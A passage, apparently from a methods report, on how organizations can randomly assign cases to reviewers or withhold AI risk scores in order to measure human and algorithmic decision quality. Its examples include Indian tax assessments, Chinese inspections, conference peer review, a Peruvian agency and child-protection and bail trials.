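Random routing needs many cases for each reviewer. If reviewers refuse 30% of claims, luck typically moves one reviewer's rate over 200 claims by √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. In the 20-reviewer office, the real differences among reviewers who saw the advice were about as large, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Luck and real differences together would produce a spread of about 4.4 points. *Leniency Designs* warns that this kind of noise makes decision-makers look more varied than they are. With 2,000 claims per reviewer, the error from luck falls to 1 point, but a reviewer who decides 50 claims a month needs more than three years to decide that many.

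Randomized withholding has a different problem, which statisticians call *clustering*, if the office randomizes people instead of claims. The office could simply show the advice to ten reviewers and hide it from the other ten, but one careless reviewer in the second group would raise the group's error rate through every claim they handled. Collecting more claims from the same ten people would measure their performance more precisely, but it wouldn't make them more typical of reviewers in general.

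*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) shows how to allow for it. The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, is here the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between reviewers. If each reviewer decides *m* cases, the office needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many cases as it would if it randomized them one by one. Each group must also have more than *n* × ρ reviewers, where *n* is the number of cases each group would need under case-by-case randomization.

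The minimum number of reviewers can be high even when reviewers are similar. Suppose their true error rates have a standard deviation of only one percentage point. Then ρ is about 0.0019, and multiplying by 8,150 gives between 15 and 16, so each group needs at least 16 reviewers. The office has ten, so its chance of detecting the one-point rise can't get much above 60%, however many claims they decide. With 32 reviewers in each group, about 500 claims per reviewer would be enough.

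Hemming and colleagues met this limit when planning a real trial of breastfeeding support, which had 40 midwifery teams and was meant to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50% of mothers. Similar trials had found values of ρ between 0.005 and 0.07. The trial would need 22 mothers per team if ρ were 0.005, but no number of mothers per team would be enough if it were 0.07.

The office can avoid most of this by randomizing each claim, so that every reviewer decides some claims with the advice and some without. A careless reviewer then raises the error rate in both groups of claims. The drawback is carry-over from one claim to the next. Designs that follow reviewers over time can account for carry-over, but they need many more reviewers. In simulations of growing reliance on an algorithm, *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* found that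 such a design needed about 175 reviewers to become more accurate than case-by-case randomization when carry-over was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. For a small office, a slightly biased estimate from randomized claims may be the best available.

Analysts often widen their margins of error for clustering as a precaution, even when chance decided each case separately. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that this can be a serious mistake. They simulated 100 groups of about 1,000 people each, with a treatment that helped half the groups and did equal harm to the other half. Adjusting for clustering made the margin of error about 25 times as wide, but the unadjusted margin was correct because all the groups were in the sample and chance had assigned each person individually.

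The benefits office can follow the same rule if it only wants to know about its own 20 reviewers. If it wants to predict how the advice would affect reviewers elsewhere, its 20 are a sample, and the margin has to allow for the reviewers it didn't observe. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, which is about people who read medical images, recommends at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers outside the study.

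### What a small office can do

An office with 100 claims a month would need more than 13 years to decide 16,300. If it hid the advice in half its claims for a year, its estimate would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points either way. The office could detect a disastrous tool, but it couldn't tell a slightly helpful one from a slightly harmful one. NYU's *Rapid Randomized Controlled Quality Improvement Program Toolkit*, a guide for hospital staff who want to run quick trials, asks for more than 100 events a month and advises against targeting rare ones such as opioid overdoses in the emergency room.

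Hickey and colleagues suggest pooling with other centers. Twenty offices of this size would decide 16,300 claims in about eight months. Each office should randomize its own claims, because randomizing whole offices would again mean comparing 20 clusters with different staff and claimants. Offices that can't run a joint trial can still agree to measure the same outcome and combine their results later. Hickey and colleagues mention this as a reason some statisticians accept trials that are too small on their own. The pooled average may hide an office where the advice does harm.

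Small offices can learn more about decisions than about errors. In the earlier example, reviewers matched the AI on 80% of claims without its advice and on 94% with it. Detecting a difference that large takes about 90 claims in each group. Even if the office hid the advice on only one claim in ten, it would need fewer than 700 claims in all. An office with 100 claims a month could therefore find out within a year whether its AI was changing decisions, and repeat the test the next year.

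To learn about quality, the office can concentrate on the claims where reviewers and the AI disagree. Suppose it runs an audit holdout on a random half of the claims that reviewers want to refuse and the AI would pay. The margin of error for a percentage is at most about 1/√n, so 100 such claims would be enough to estimate the share of correct refusals to within ten percentage points. A random sample of all claims would need to include more than 3,000 to yield the same 100, since only 3% of claims in the example involved such a disagreement. But blocking these refusals is riskier than experimenting on claims picked at random, because a reviewer has already looked at each claim and thought the AI was wrong. If two-thirds of the refusals were right, blocking 100 of them would cause 67 wrongful payments and prevent 33 wrongful refusals.

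An office may also want to vary the random share, perhaps hiding half of the advice while the AI is new and a tenth later on. It then has to record the probability that applied to each claim. Suppose an office decides 1,000 claims a month and the advice makes no difference. In January the claims are easy, reviewers get 3% wrong, and the office hides the advice on half. In February the claims are hard, reviewers get 9% wrong, and the office hides the advice on a tenth. Over the two months combined, the error rate is 4% without the advice and 6.9% with it. The advice seems to do harm only because most of the claims decided without it came from the easy month.

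Weighting each claim by one divided by the probability of the assignment it received corrects this. In January, hidden and shown claims each count as two. In February, a hidden claim counts as ten and a shown claim as about 1.1. Both error rates are then 6%. *Randomization in the age of platform trials* recommends changing the probability only between periods.

Changing the share in response to the results is riskier. *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials* calls reliable estimation after such a trial an ongoing methodological problem, but a method developed with the IRS shows that it can be done. The IRS audits tax returns partly to collect unpaid tax and partly to estimate how much goes unpaid overall. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) describes an algorithm that does both, adjusting its choice of returns as it learns. It brought in comparable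 revenue and kept the overall estimate unbiased, but the estimate was less precise.

Fixing the analysis in advance requires no extra cases and matters most when data are scarce. An office that compares ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if the AI has no effect. In NYU's project template, staff write down the main outcome, the smallest effect worth detecting, the number of cases needed and the conditions for stopping early. They also write down what they will consider if they find no significant difference, which NYU says is the result of most such tests.

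Some quantities in the plan will be guesses, so it helps to try several values for each. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports a trial in which clinicians saw an AI's advice on all but one randomly chosen case. The researchers set a target of 250 participants in advance, after checking that this would give more than 80% power to detect the effect they were looking for at any intra-cluster correlation from 0.1 to 0.4.

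## Organizations that already choose reviewers at random

Some large organizations already assign reviewers at random, mainly to prevent bribery, favoritism and harassment. Their systems produce much of the data an office would need to measure how much its reviewers differ. One drawback is that random assignment can send a difficult case to someone who isn't good at that kind of case. India's tax department, Chinese inspectorates and computer science conferences have all accepted this drawback to some extent, and an experiment in Peru gives an idea of how large it can be.

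### India's faceless tax assessments

Indian tax officers used to examine the returns of people in their own area, often meeting taxpayers or their accountants in person, so either side could propose a bribe. The government announced a replacement in September 2019, according to NCAER's *Evaluation of India's Faceless E-Assessment Tax Scheme*, a project page from an Indian research institute. Under what is now the Faceless Assessment Scheme, taxpayers don't know who is examining their return or where that person works. India Briefing's *Tax Scrutiny in India to Go 'Faceless'* quotes Prime Minister Narendra Modi as saying that taxpayers would have no opportunity to get to know tax officials or influence them.

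The Income Tax Department chooses which returns to examine before it assigns them to officers at random. Software first selects returns that look risky. A national center then uses an automated allocation system to assign each one to an "assessment unit", which in law means a tax officer. The department's *How do I Face Faceless Assessment* explains that an officer in a different city examines the return anonymously. The officer can ask other units to verify facts or value a property. The center may send the officer's proposal to a review unit, whose changes the officer can accept or reject. All messages, including those between officials, pass through the center. A taxpayer who faces a higher bill can ask for a hearing by video.

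The scheme is still running and covers all regular assessments except international tax cases and those that follow searches or surveys, according to the Income Tax Department's *Faceless Assessments* (2026). New India Samachar (2024), a government magazine, reports 274,000 faceless assessments in the financial year 2023–24. The benefits office in the earlier examples, which decides 1,000 claims a month, would take almost 23 years to decide that many.

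It is less clear whether the allocation is random enough to measure officers. The Central Board of Direct Taxes (2022) defines it as an algorithm for "randomised allocation of cases" that uses tools such as artificial intelligence "to optimise the use of resources". Those two aims can conflict. The system might draw lots among officers who have time for another case, which would be random routing with unequal probabilities. Or it might send nearly all property cases to the officers who handle them fastest, leaving little to chance. TaxGuru's *Faceless Assessment and Re-Assessment under Income Tax Act* summarizes the rules and describes the allocation as random but based on a risk management tool, which fits either possibility.

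An analyst could adjust for unequal assignment probabilities if the system saved them, but the legal definition doesn't require it to. Without them, the analyst could still check whether different officers receive similar cases. If one officer's taxpayers have far larger incomes than another's, the system isn't assigning cases with equal probability. Similar cases would be reassuring, though the algorithm might still be using information the analyst doesn't have.

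No published study appears to use the allocations to measure how much officers differ. The government asked NCAER to assess the scheme by surveying taxpayers about its speed, transparency and ease of use. NCAER lists the project as completed but gives no results, and a survey of taxpayers can't show whether two officers would tax the same return differently. An official quoted by Lokmat Times offered early figures as evidence that the scheme had nearly eliminated harassment. Of the first 58,319 cases, officers had closed 7,116 without adding to the taxpayer's declared income and had proposed additions in 291. But more than 50,000 cases were still open, and the simple ones probably finished first. The official also gave no figures for similar cases under the old system.

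The scheme would be a good place to study human influence because officers also work with an algorithm. The department's 2026 guide describes an automated tool that examines draft assessment orders, with the stated aim of reducing officers' discretion. If the department saved the allocation probabilities and the officers' first drafts, it could compare how much officers' orders differ from one another before and after the tool examines them.

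Random allocation gave up the local knowledge that the old system was supposed to provide. Hindustan Times (2024) describes the traditional belief that officers who worked in one area would learn where people there hid income. Business Standard reports tax advisers' complaints that some taxpayers need a longer discussion to explain complicated finances, and that some miss deadlines because nobody emails them when a notice appears online. The backlog of appeals has also grown. The lottery may not have caused these problems, since the scheme replaced local officers and face-to-face meetings at the same time. Another office could choose reviewers at random and still let people meet them.

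Investigators also allege that a group of officials and accountants found a way around the scheme. India's Central Bureau of Investigation searched 18 places in February 2025 after a complaint from the tax department, according to The Free Press Journal's *CBI Arrests IRS Officer, CA In Alleged Sabotage*. The bureau arrested a deputy tax commissioner and an accountant that April. The New Indian's *CBI Arrests IRS Officer and Private Individual* reports the allegation that they took bribes to tell taxpayers with large pending cases who was handling their case and what that officer was looking into. If that is true, taxpayers could find out who their officer was even though they couldn't choose one, which weakens a scheme that depends on secrecy as much as on chance. Leaks would also complicate any measurement, because random routing would show that an officer was unusually lenient but not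 whether the reason was judgment or a bribe.

### China's double random inspections

In 2015 China's State Council told ministries to use random inspections widely. People call the system "double random" because officials choose both the firm and the inspector at random. Choosing the firm this way is meant to protect businesses from repeated visits. At a briefing in 2018, a deputy head of the national market regulator said that 54 departments had enforcement powers and that their repeated checks annoyed businesses. Choosing the inspector at random makes it harder for a firm to hide problems through personal connections.

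The draws take place at the provincial level, from one list of firms and one of inspectors. Inspectors follow a checklist, and a public website shows the results within 20 days. The same official said that about 5% of firms would be drawn each year. China then had 31 million enterprises, so that would mean roughly 1.5 million inspections a year. The regulator was planning to add food, medicine and intellectual property to its lists, and to encourage random checks in other fields, including tax.

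Choosing firms at random lets researchers estimate how common violations are and what an inspection changes. If inspectors are chosen at random, researchers can also see whether some find more violations than others. Studies have mostly used the random choice of firms. For example, EPIC-China's *“双随机”抽查与企业的边际减排成本* (2021) describes a project that uses random environmental inspections to estimate what it costs different kinds of firms to cut pollution.

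The most detailed check on whether a Chinese draw is random concerns inspections of companies that had applied to sell shares to the public for the first time. China's securities regulator used a computer program to select companies at random for inspection, with bankers and journalists watching. In *Public Enforcement and IPO Reporting Quality in Weak Institutional Environments*, Fan, Guo and Ke saw reasons to doubt that the selection was random, because the regulator had few inspectors and an applicant might have influenced officials. They compared the selected companies with the rest on profits, debt, ownership, choice of auditor and distance from the regulator's local office, and found no significant differences.

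Because the draw looked random, Fan and colleagues could estimate the effect of an inspection. Applications from selected companies failed more often. Selected companies that were approved were 2.3 percentage points less likely to correct a published report later, compared with an average rate of 7%. Inspections may have produced the second result only by keeping the worst companies off the market, without making the inspected companies more honest.

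None of this measures inspectors, which would require knowing who visited each firm and who else could have been drawn. If everyone on a list has an equal chance, saving the list is enough to work out the probabilities. Officials would also have to mark which visits came from the lottery, because complaints and tips prompt other visits. From late 2016 the regulator also inspected applicants whose paperwork raised serious concerns, but it didn't disclose which ones, so Fan and colleagues' comparison group probably contains some inspected companies. Other draws are too small to compare inspectors. The securities regulator also draws two of about 40 audit firms a year, along with people to inspect them, which came to six inspections between 2016 and 2018.

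A regulator that picks firms at random can't focus on the ones where it expects problems. Duflo and colleagues (2018) compared random environmental inspections in India with inspections that regulators targeted at their own discretion. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, group that study with others in which removing officials' discretion can reduce performance, particularly when officials know things that are missing from the data. This is an argument against choosing all firms at random, but an office that only wants to measure its reviewers can avoid the problem by choosing cases however it likes and assigning reviewers to them at random, as India does.

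### Limiting the odds in peer review

Large computer science conferences have to find reviewers for thousands of papers at once. Software gives each pair of reviewer and paper a similarity score. The score usually combines the reviewer's earlier publications, the subject areas that the reviewer and authors selected, and the reviewer's "bids" for papers they would like to read. The software then looks for the assignment with the highest total score.

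A reviewer who understands this system can cheat by bidding for a friend's paper and praising it in return for a favor, or by bidding for a rival's paper and attacking it. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes limiting the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper. With a limit of 50%, a dishonest reviewer has at most an even chance of getting the paper they want, whatever they bid.

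The method has two steps. The first chooses a probability for every pairing. If *S* is the similarity score of a pairing and *F* is its probability, the software maximizes the expected total score:

Sum over all pairings of *S* × *F*, with every *F* between 0 and *q*

Here *q* is the limit. Each paper's probabilities must add up to the number of reviewers it needs, and each reviewer's must add up to no more than the number of papers that person can take. Suppose a paper needs one reviewer, its best match scores 0.9 and the next best scores 0.7. Without a limit, the best match gets the paper. With a limit of 50%, each of the two gets it half the time, and the expected score falls to 0.8.

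The second step turns the probabilities into an actual assignment. The method of Jecmen and colleagues shifts probability around a loop of reviewers and papers, raising the probability of some pairings and lowering that of others by the same amount, until every pairing is either certain or impossible. With two papers, two reviewers and every probability at 50%, it chooses with equal chances between the two ways of giving each reviewer one paper. Each pairing still happens half the time, and each paper gets a reviewer. If a separate coin toss decided each pairing, one reviewer might get both papers and the other none, or a paper might get no reviewer.

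Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. A limit of 50% kept 90.8% of the highest possible similarity score. Organizers can set a lower limit for pairings they find suspicious, such as a reviewer who has written papers with the author. They can also prevent two people at the same university from reviewing the same paper, because two dishonest reviewers out of three could outvote the honest one. This rule didn't reduce the similarity score further.

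The lottery also makes it easier to share data with researchers. If a conference published its similarity scores and software, outsiders could recover only the probability that each reviewer got each paper. Without the lottery, they could rerun the assignment and find out who had reviewed which paper. Organizations that keep reviewers' names secret, as India's tax department tries to, could in principle let researchers study the lottery without identifying who got which case.

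### Using the probabilities to test other rules

An organization that knows how likely each reviewer was to get each case can use *inverse-probability weighting* to estimate how a different way of assigning cases would have worked, without trying it. The benefits office used the same method to correct its figures when the share of hidden advice changed between January and February. Suppose two caseworkers, Rosa and Tom, share 200 claims. Rosa specializes in complex claims, so the office gives her each complex claim with an 80% chance and each simple claim with a 20% chance. Auditors later establish the right answers.

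| Type of claim | Caseworker | Chance of getting each claim | Claims decided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Rosa | 20% | 20 | 19 |
| Simple | Tom | 80% | 80 | 76 |
| Complex | Rosa | 80% | 80 | 68 |
| Complex | Tom | 20% | 20 | 15 |

Tom is right on 91 of his 100 claims and Rosa on 87 of hers, but most of Tom's claims were simple. To estimate how each would have done on all 200 claims, the office counts each correct decision as one divided by the chance that the reviewer would get that claim. Rosa's 19 correct decisions on simple claims count five times each, which makes 95. Her 68 on complex claims count 1.25 times each, which makes 85. Her total is 180 out of 200, or 90%. The same calculation gives Tom 170 out of 200, or 85%, which is five points lower than Rosa.

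To test a new rule for assigning claims, the office gives each decision this weight:

Weight = probability of that assignment under the new rule / probability under the old rule

If every complex claim had gone to Rosa and every simple one to Tom, the estimate would be 180 correct decisions, or 90%. If a coin toss had decided who got each claim, it would be 175, or 87.5%. The actual 80–20 lottery produced 178, or 89%. The office can therefore estimate that its lottery lowered accuracy by one percentage point compared with full specialization, and that an even lottery would have lowered it by 2.5 points.

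The estimates become imprecise when a reviewer has a small probability of being assigned a type of claim. Each of Tom's complex claims counts five times, so one more correct decision would raise his estimated accuracy by 2.5 points. If Rosa had received every complex claim, no weighting could have shown how Tom would have handled them.

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to two events that had adopted the lottery to prevent fraud. One was AAAI 2022, a large artificial intelligence conference, where the lottery assigned each of 8,450 papers to one of 3,145 senior reviewers. No paper could have more than a 52% chance of going to any particular reviewer. The other was a 2021 workshop on data privacy with 95 papers and 35 reviewers, where the limit was 50%.

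Many of the pairings Saveski and colleagues wanted to study had no chance of happening, just as Tom couldn't have reviewed a complex claim if Rosa had received them all. The researchers gave these pairings a range of possible scores instead of a single number. When they assumed only that the missing scores fell within the scale, the ranges for AAAI were too wide to be useful. They narrowed them by assuming, for example, that a reviewer who was a better match for a paper on every measure wouldn't produce a worse review. That is only roughly true, since in pairs of real AAAI reviews where one reviewer was the better match, that reviewer's review had an equal or higher expertise score about 76% of the time.

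The lottery seems to have lowered reviewers' expertise very little. At AAAI, a limit of 60% or more would have raised average expertise slightly. At the workshop, dropping the limit would have made little difference. Saveski and colleagues don't give a single figure for the loss, but they estimated that, among pairings the AAAI lottery allowed, the closest matches would have averaged about 3.48 for expertise on a scale from 0 to 5, and the least close about 3.34. The lottery's own result presumably lies between the two.

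Even the worst of those matches was fairly close, because the software had already favored pairings with high similarity scores. So the result doesn't mean that a reviewer drawn from the whole pool would do nearly as well. The measure of quality is also a problem, because reviewers rated their own expertise on a paper's topic after reading it. Someone who feels like an expert can still miss a mistake, and an outsider may read more carefully. The study can't show whether the lottery led to worse decisions about which papers to accept.

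Organizers introduced the lottery to combat fraud, but its results could also help them improve matching. At the workshop, giving more weight to reviewers' earlier publications and less to their bids would probably have found reviewers with more expertise. Saveski and colleagues tested assignment rules and didn't try to measure individual reviewers. AAAI would have been a poor place to do that, because no senior reviewer had more than four papers in that stage, so chance would have hidden most differences between them.

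### What managers knew in Peru

A conference can estimate expertise from a reviewer's publications, but in many offices a manager knows best who is good at what. Ferreira and Cermeño León tested how useful that knowledge is in an experiment with OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Its legal analysts decide whether companies have broken environmental rules and propose fines. A case lapses if the agency doesn't finish it within nine months of notifying the company of the charges, or twelve with an extension.

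In 2023 the agency had a large backlog and was hiring dozens of temporary analysts to clear it. Managers normally chose who got each case. The agency built an algorithm to assign cases instead, based on each case's complexity, its deadline and the number of days it would probably take. For the experiment, the algorithm drew up a list of cases for every analyst. The agency then erased the lists of a randomly chosen group of analysts and asked managers to distribute those cases themselves. In the final data, managers had assigned 572 cases to 39 analysts, and the algorithm had assigned 833 cases to 56 analysts.

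Analysts finished about 40% of all cases by the end of the year. They finished 44.1% of the cases that managers assigned and 37.8% of those that the algorithm assigned. After Ferreira and Cermeño León adjusted for differences between analysts and between cases, the completion rate was about 5 percentage points lower for the algorithm's cases. The evidence for this gap is moderate. When they reshuffled the assignments at random many times, a gap that large appeared about 7% of the time. Without most of the adjustments, the estimated gap was 4.3 points and could easily have arisen by chance.

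This is probably because managers gave hard cases to experienced people. When managers assigned the cases, analysts with above-average experience were about 15 percentage points more likely than others to get a complex one, after adjustment. Under the algorithm, the difference was only 3 points and could have been due to chance. The algorithm also seemed to do harm mainly in complex cases, where it cut the share finished on time by about 9.5 points, compared with less than one point for simple cases. This contrast is only weakly significant, and another test in the study found no clear difference between simple and complex cases.

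Managers also knew which analysts wrote well and stayed reliable under pressure, and the algorithm had no data on either. Equal workloads don't seem to have been the problem, because the algorithm did about as badly in teams where managers spread work evenly as in teams where they didn't. Ferreira and Cermeño León found no difference in fines or in the rate of appeals, so careless work doesn't seem to explain why the managers' cases finished faster. However, they could examine those outcomes only for cases that had got far enough.

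The algorithm put urgent cases first and balanced workloads, which a simple lottery wouldn't do, so the 5 points are not an estimate of the loss from random routing. But the algorithm also weakened the link between hard cases and experienced analysts, and a lottery among all analysts would remove that link completely. The experiment therefore gives a reason to expect some loss from an unrestricted lottery in complex legal work, but doesn't show how much. The 5 points may overstate even the algorithm's loss, because managers had to assign cases for only some of the analysts and so may have given each choice more thought than usual.

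### Drawing among qualified reviewers

An office can keep most of the benefit of expert matching by choosing at random only among people qualified for the case. The peer review lottery works roughly this way, since it gives most pairings no chance. In Peru, a manager could have named three suitable analysts for each complex case and picked one at random. The manager's favorite might have a 60% chance and the other two 20% each. The assignment would still reflect the manager's knowledge, and the agency could also compare the three analysts on similar cases.

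How much to leave to chance depends on how much reviewers differ. If Rosa were only slightly better than Tom at complex claims, an even lottery would barely affect the quality of decisions and would give the most precise comparison. If Tom often made serious mistakes on them, the office should probably give him none, even though it then couldn't measure how he would do. When the office doesn't know, it can start with a small probability for the less experienced person and have someone check the results. Probabilities much below 10% aren't very useful, because each case that person gets then counts more than ten times in the estimate, which ends up depending on a handful of decisions.

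The groups of qualified reviewers should overlap. Suppose three specialists handle all the medical claims and seven generalists handle everything else. The office can use the lottery to learn whether one specialist is stricter than another, but it can't compare specialists with generalists, because the two groups never decide the same kind of claim. If two of the specialists also took some non-medical claims, the office could compare them with the generalists on those. If only one specialist is qualified for a type of claim, the office can't compare that specialist with anyone on it.

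For every draw, the system needs to save who was eligible, each person's probability, whom the lottery chose and who ended up making the decision. It can't reconstruct this later from a staff list. If one of four eligible caseworkers is on vacation, an even lottery gives the others a 33% chance instead of 25%, so the correct weights change too.

The original random assignment matters because people swap cases. A caseworker who can hand back difficult claims will end up with easier cases than everyone else and look more accurate. In Peru, about 6% of the cases moved to a different analyst after the lists were drawn up. Ferreira and Cermeño León therefore compared the groups as they were originally assigned, regardless of who ended up doing the work. The agency also dropped whole lists after the draw, which is harder to correct for. The managers' group shrank from 46 lists to 39, and the algorithm's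 from 58 to 56. The remaining groups looked similar, but the dropped lists may have differed in ways the data didn't capture.

Managers will sometimes insist that a case go to a particular person. The office can allow this by setting that person's probability to 100%, but the case then can't be used to compare reviewers. If managers do this mainly with the hardest cases, the office will learn how much reviewers differ on easier cases but will learn less about the hardest ones, where human judgment may matter most.

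## Field trials that withheld AI advice at random

A court and several child protection agencies have run versions of the benefits office's experiment on real cases. People made every decision, and chance determined whether they saw a risk score first. These trials measure what the score adds to human judgment, but researchers have to infer what people add to the score.

### Bail hearings in Dane County

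In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which lets the person go without depositing money. The trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of scores for the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. The scores depend on age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns them into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond.

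In a random half of hearings, the judge didn't get the PSA. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, only about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the final results could differ. The decisions also came from a single judge. Grimon and Mills (2026) note this in *Better Together?* as a difference from their own trial of a child protection tool.

The judge went against the PSA in just over 30% of cases, usually by choosing the more lenient option. Seeing the PSA raised agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. By the reasoning used for the benefits office, the PSA changed at least 5.6% of decisions, and possibly many more.

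Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the PSA had no statistically significant effect on how often the judge made either of two kinds of mistake: requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed a new crime if released on a signature bond, and accepting a signature bond from someone who then committed one. They also looked for types of case in which the PSA would help, and it seemed worth showing only when the risks of missing court and of new crime were both fairly high and it also flagged a risk of violence. Showing it only in those cases would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point.

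The judge differed from the PSA mostly by being more lenient. Following the PSA in every case would have meant more unnecessary cash bail. The data favor the judge if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. At any lower ratio, the range of possible results is too wide to say which does better. The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model that is now well out of date, and it was harsher than the judge too.

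### A risk score for child protection

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. Each weekday morning, teams of about five child protection workers read new reports of abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. They have a few minutes for each report, must decide unanimously, and investigate about 30% of the reports.

The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of entering foster care within two years. That risk is below 0.5% for a child who scores 1, and 48% for a child who scores 20. The score mostly summarizes the family's past contact with child protection, which workers could look up anyway. It doesn't take the new report into account, and it comes with no recommendation.

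Workers looked up every report in the same program, but it showed no score for families in the comparison group. The trial assigned whole households at random, and a family stayed in its group if it was reported again. This mattered because children in the trial averaged 2.2 reports each. If each report had been randomized separately, a family reported twice would have had a 75% chance of its score appearing at least once, and few of the most troubled families would have gone without it throughout. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. Workers didn't have to use the tool, but they recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

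The overall rate of investigations stayed about the same. More surprisingly, workers who saw the scores were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children. In both groups, a child's score had almost no relationship to the chance of an investigation. There are sensible reasons for this. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and forbids one if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect, however long the history. Many high-scoring families had also had a recent visit, so another might not have achieved much. (An earlier draft reported that workers who saw the scores became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills traced this to 544 children whose cases went to an overflow group that never consulted the tool, and the 2026 version leaves them out.)

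The score changed which children the agency investigated. Families were assigned at random, so children in the two groups faced the same average danger at the start. Among the children whom workers decided not to investigate, those in the score group later had somewhat fewer hospital visits of the kinds linked to maltreatment. The agency hadn't investigated any of these children, so workers with the score were probably better at recognizing which children were safe. The investigations also support this. Investigators, who didn't normally see the scores themselves, found injuries on about 6% of the children they visited when the team had no score and about 11% when it did.

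An agreement log would have shown none of this, because workers investigated about the same share of high-scoring children whether or not they saw the scores.

### Did the children do better?

Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to measure harm. These records cover every child, investigated or not, so the main comparison avoids the selective labels problem. They combined six kinds of visit, including injuries, emergency admissions and drug exposure, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores workers could see. By comparison, it was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered foster care during the trial than for those who didn't. Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children to 13.

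The evidence for a benefit is moderate. If the tool did nothing, a difference in the index at least this large would appear about 5% of the time, and a difference in injuries at least as large as the one observed would appear about 7% of the time. All six kinds of visit became less common, but no single change is significant at the 5% level. Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them, and a simple count of visits gives a weaker result. The most dramatic finding is that 60% fewer children ended up in the worst 1% of the index, but that amounts to about 20 children, and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison.

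Temporary program outages during the trial support the main result. For 11% of the children in the score group, workers tried to see the score but couldn't. Those children did about as well as the comparison group, as we would expect if the benefit came from workers seeing the score.

The findings about race and income are weaker. Among children with below-median scores, workers without the tool investigated Black children far more often than other children, and this gap disappeared among workers who saw the scores. But the trial included only 170 Black children. The drop in harm also looked larger for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls. Earlier drafts presented strong evidence of this, but it depended on a software error. The corrected differences could be due to chance.

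### What the workers contributed

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, partly because the law would not have allowed it. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They made assumptions that favored the algorithm. For example, they assumed that children whom workers investigated, but whom the algorithm would have skipped, would have been no worse off without the visit. Even so, under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, workers with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone would have done.

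That difference was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish that the workers improved on the algorithm. The comparison also put the algorithm at a large disadvantage, since it had no information from the phone call that had brought the family to the agency's attention. The child protection agency had chosen this design because it was more practical and reminded workers that their own diligence and expertise still mattered. A current language model could read the notes of the call, which might leave workers less to add.

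A stronger result concerns the children with the top score of 20. Without the tool, the children in this group whom workers left uninvestigated went on to suffer much more harm than average, by almost 0.6 standard deviations. With the tool, the figure was only 0.1. If the county had required an investigation for every score of 20, it might have helped a good deal when workers couldn't see the scores. Once they could, the workers were already finding most of the children whom such a rule would have caught. (This comparison is also a little short of the usual standard of significance.)

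The teams' notes give some clues to how the score helped workers choose, even though they didn't follow it. Workers with the score were more likely to write about siblings or custody and to mention time, with words such as "new" or "previous", each by about four percentage points. The drop in harm came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left more attention for what had changed. They can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to consider the history. A third group whose workers saw only a written reminder could have tested that.

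### Listening to the workers decide

The score's influence might be easier to see in what workers say than in what they record. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts from another Colorado trial, in Douglas County. Teams were randomly selected to see the tool's scores, which also ranged from 1 to 20. The county recorded 52 meetings, and the 41 usable recordings included discussions of 207 reports.

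Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away, for instance by saying the algorithm gave too much weight to the past. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which workers changed a decision in response to a high score, and didn't find workers resisting the tool on principle.

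Two changes of mind could mean that the score hardly mattered, or that the transcripts missed some of its influence. The first reading would fit the main Douglas County trial, which according to Grimon and Mills found a small reduction in discussion time and some change in investigation rates, but was too small to detect effects on the children. The pandemic also disrupted the trial, and its lottery assigned teams by the day, so a family reported twice could fall into both groups. As for the second reading, a change of mind shows up in a transcript only if somebody has already voiced a different opinion. If the score leads a team to ask about custody before anyone has suggested a decision, it can affect the result without changing anybody's mind, and the workers might honestly say that they had ignored it. Only a comparison with teams that didn't see the score could pick up that kind of influence.

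### Northampton County

In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, supervisors did act on high scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and those with access to the tool saw a score next to the usual records. Access led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Reports of further maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

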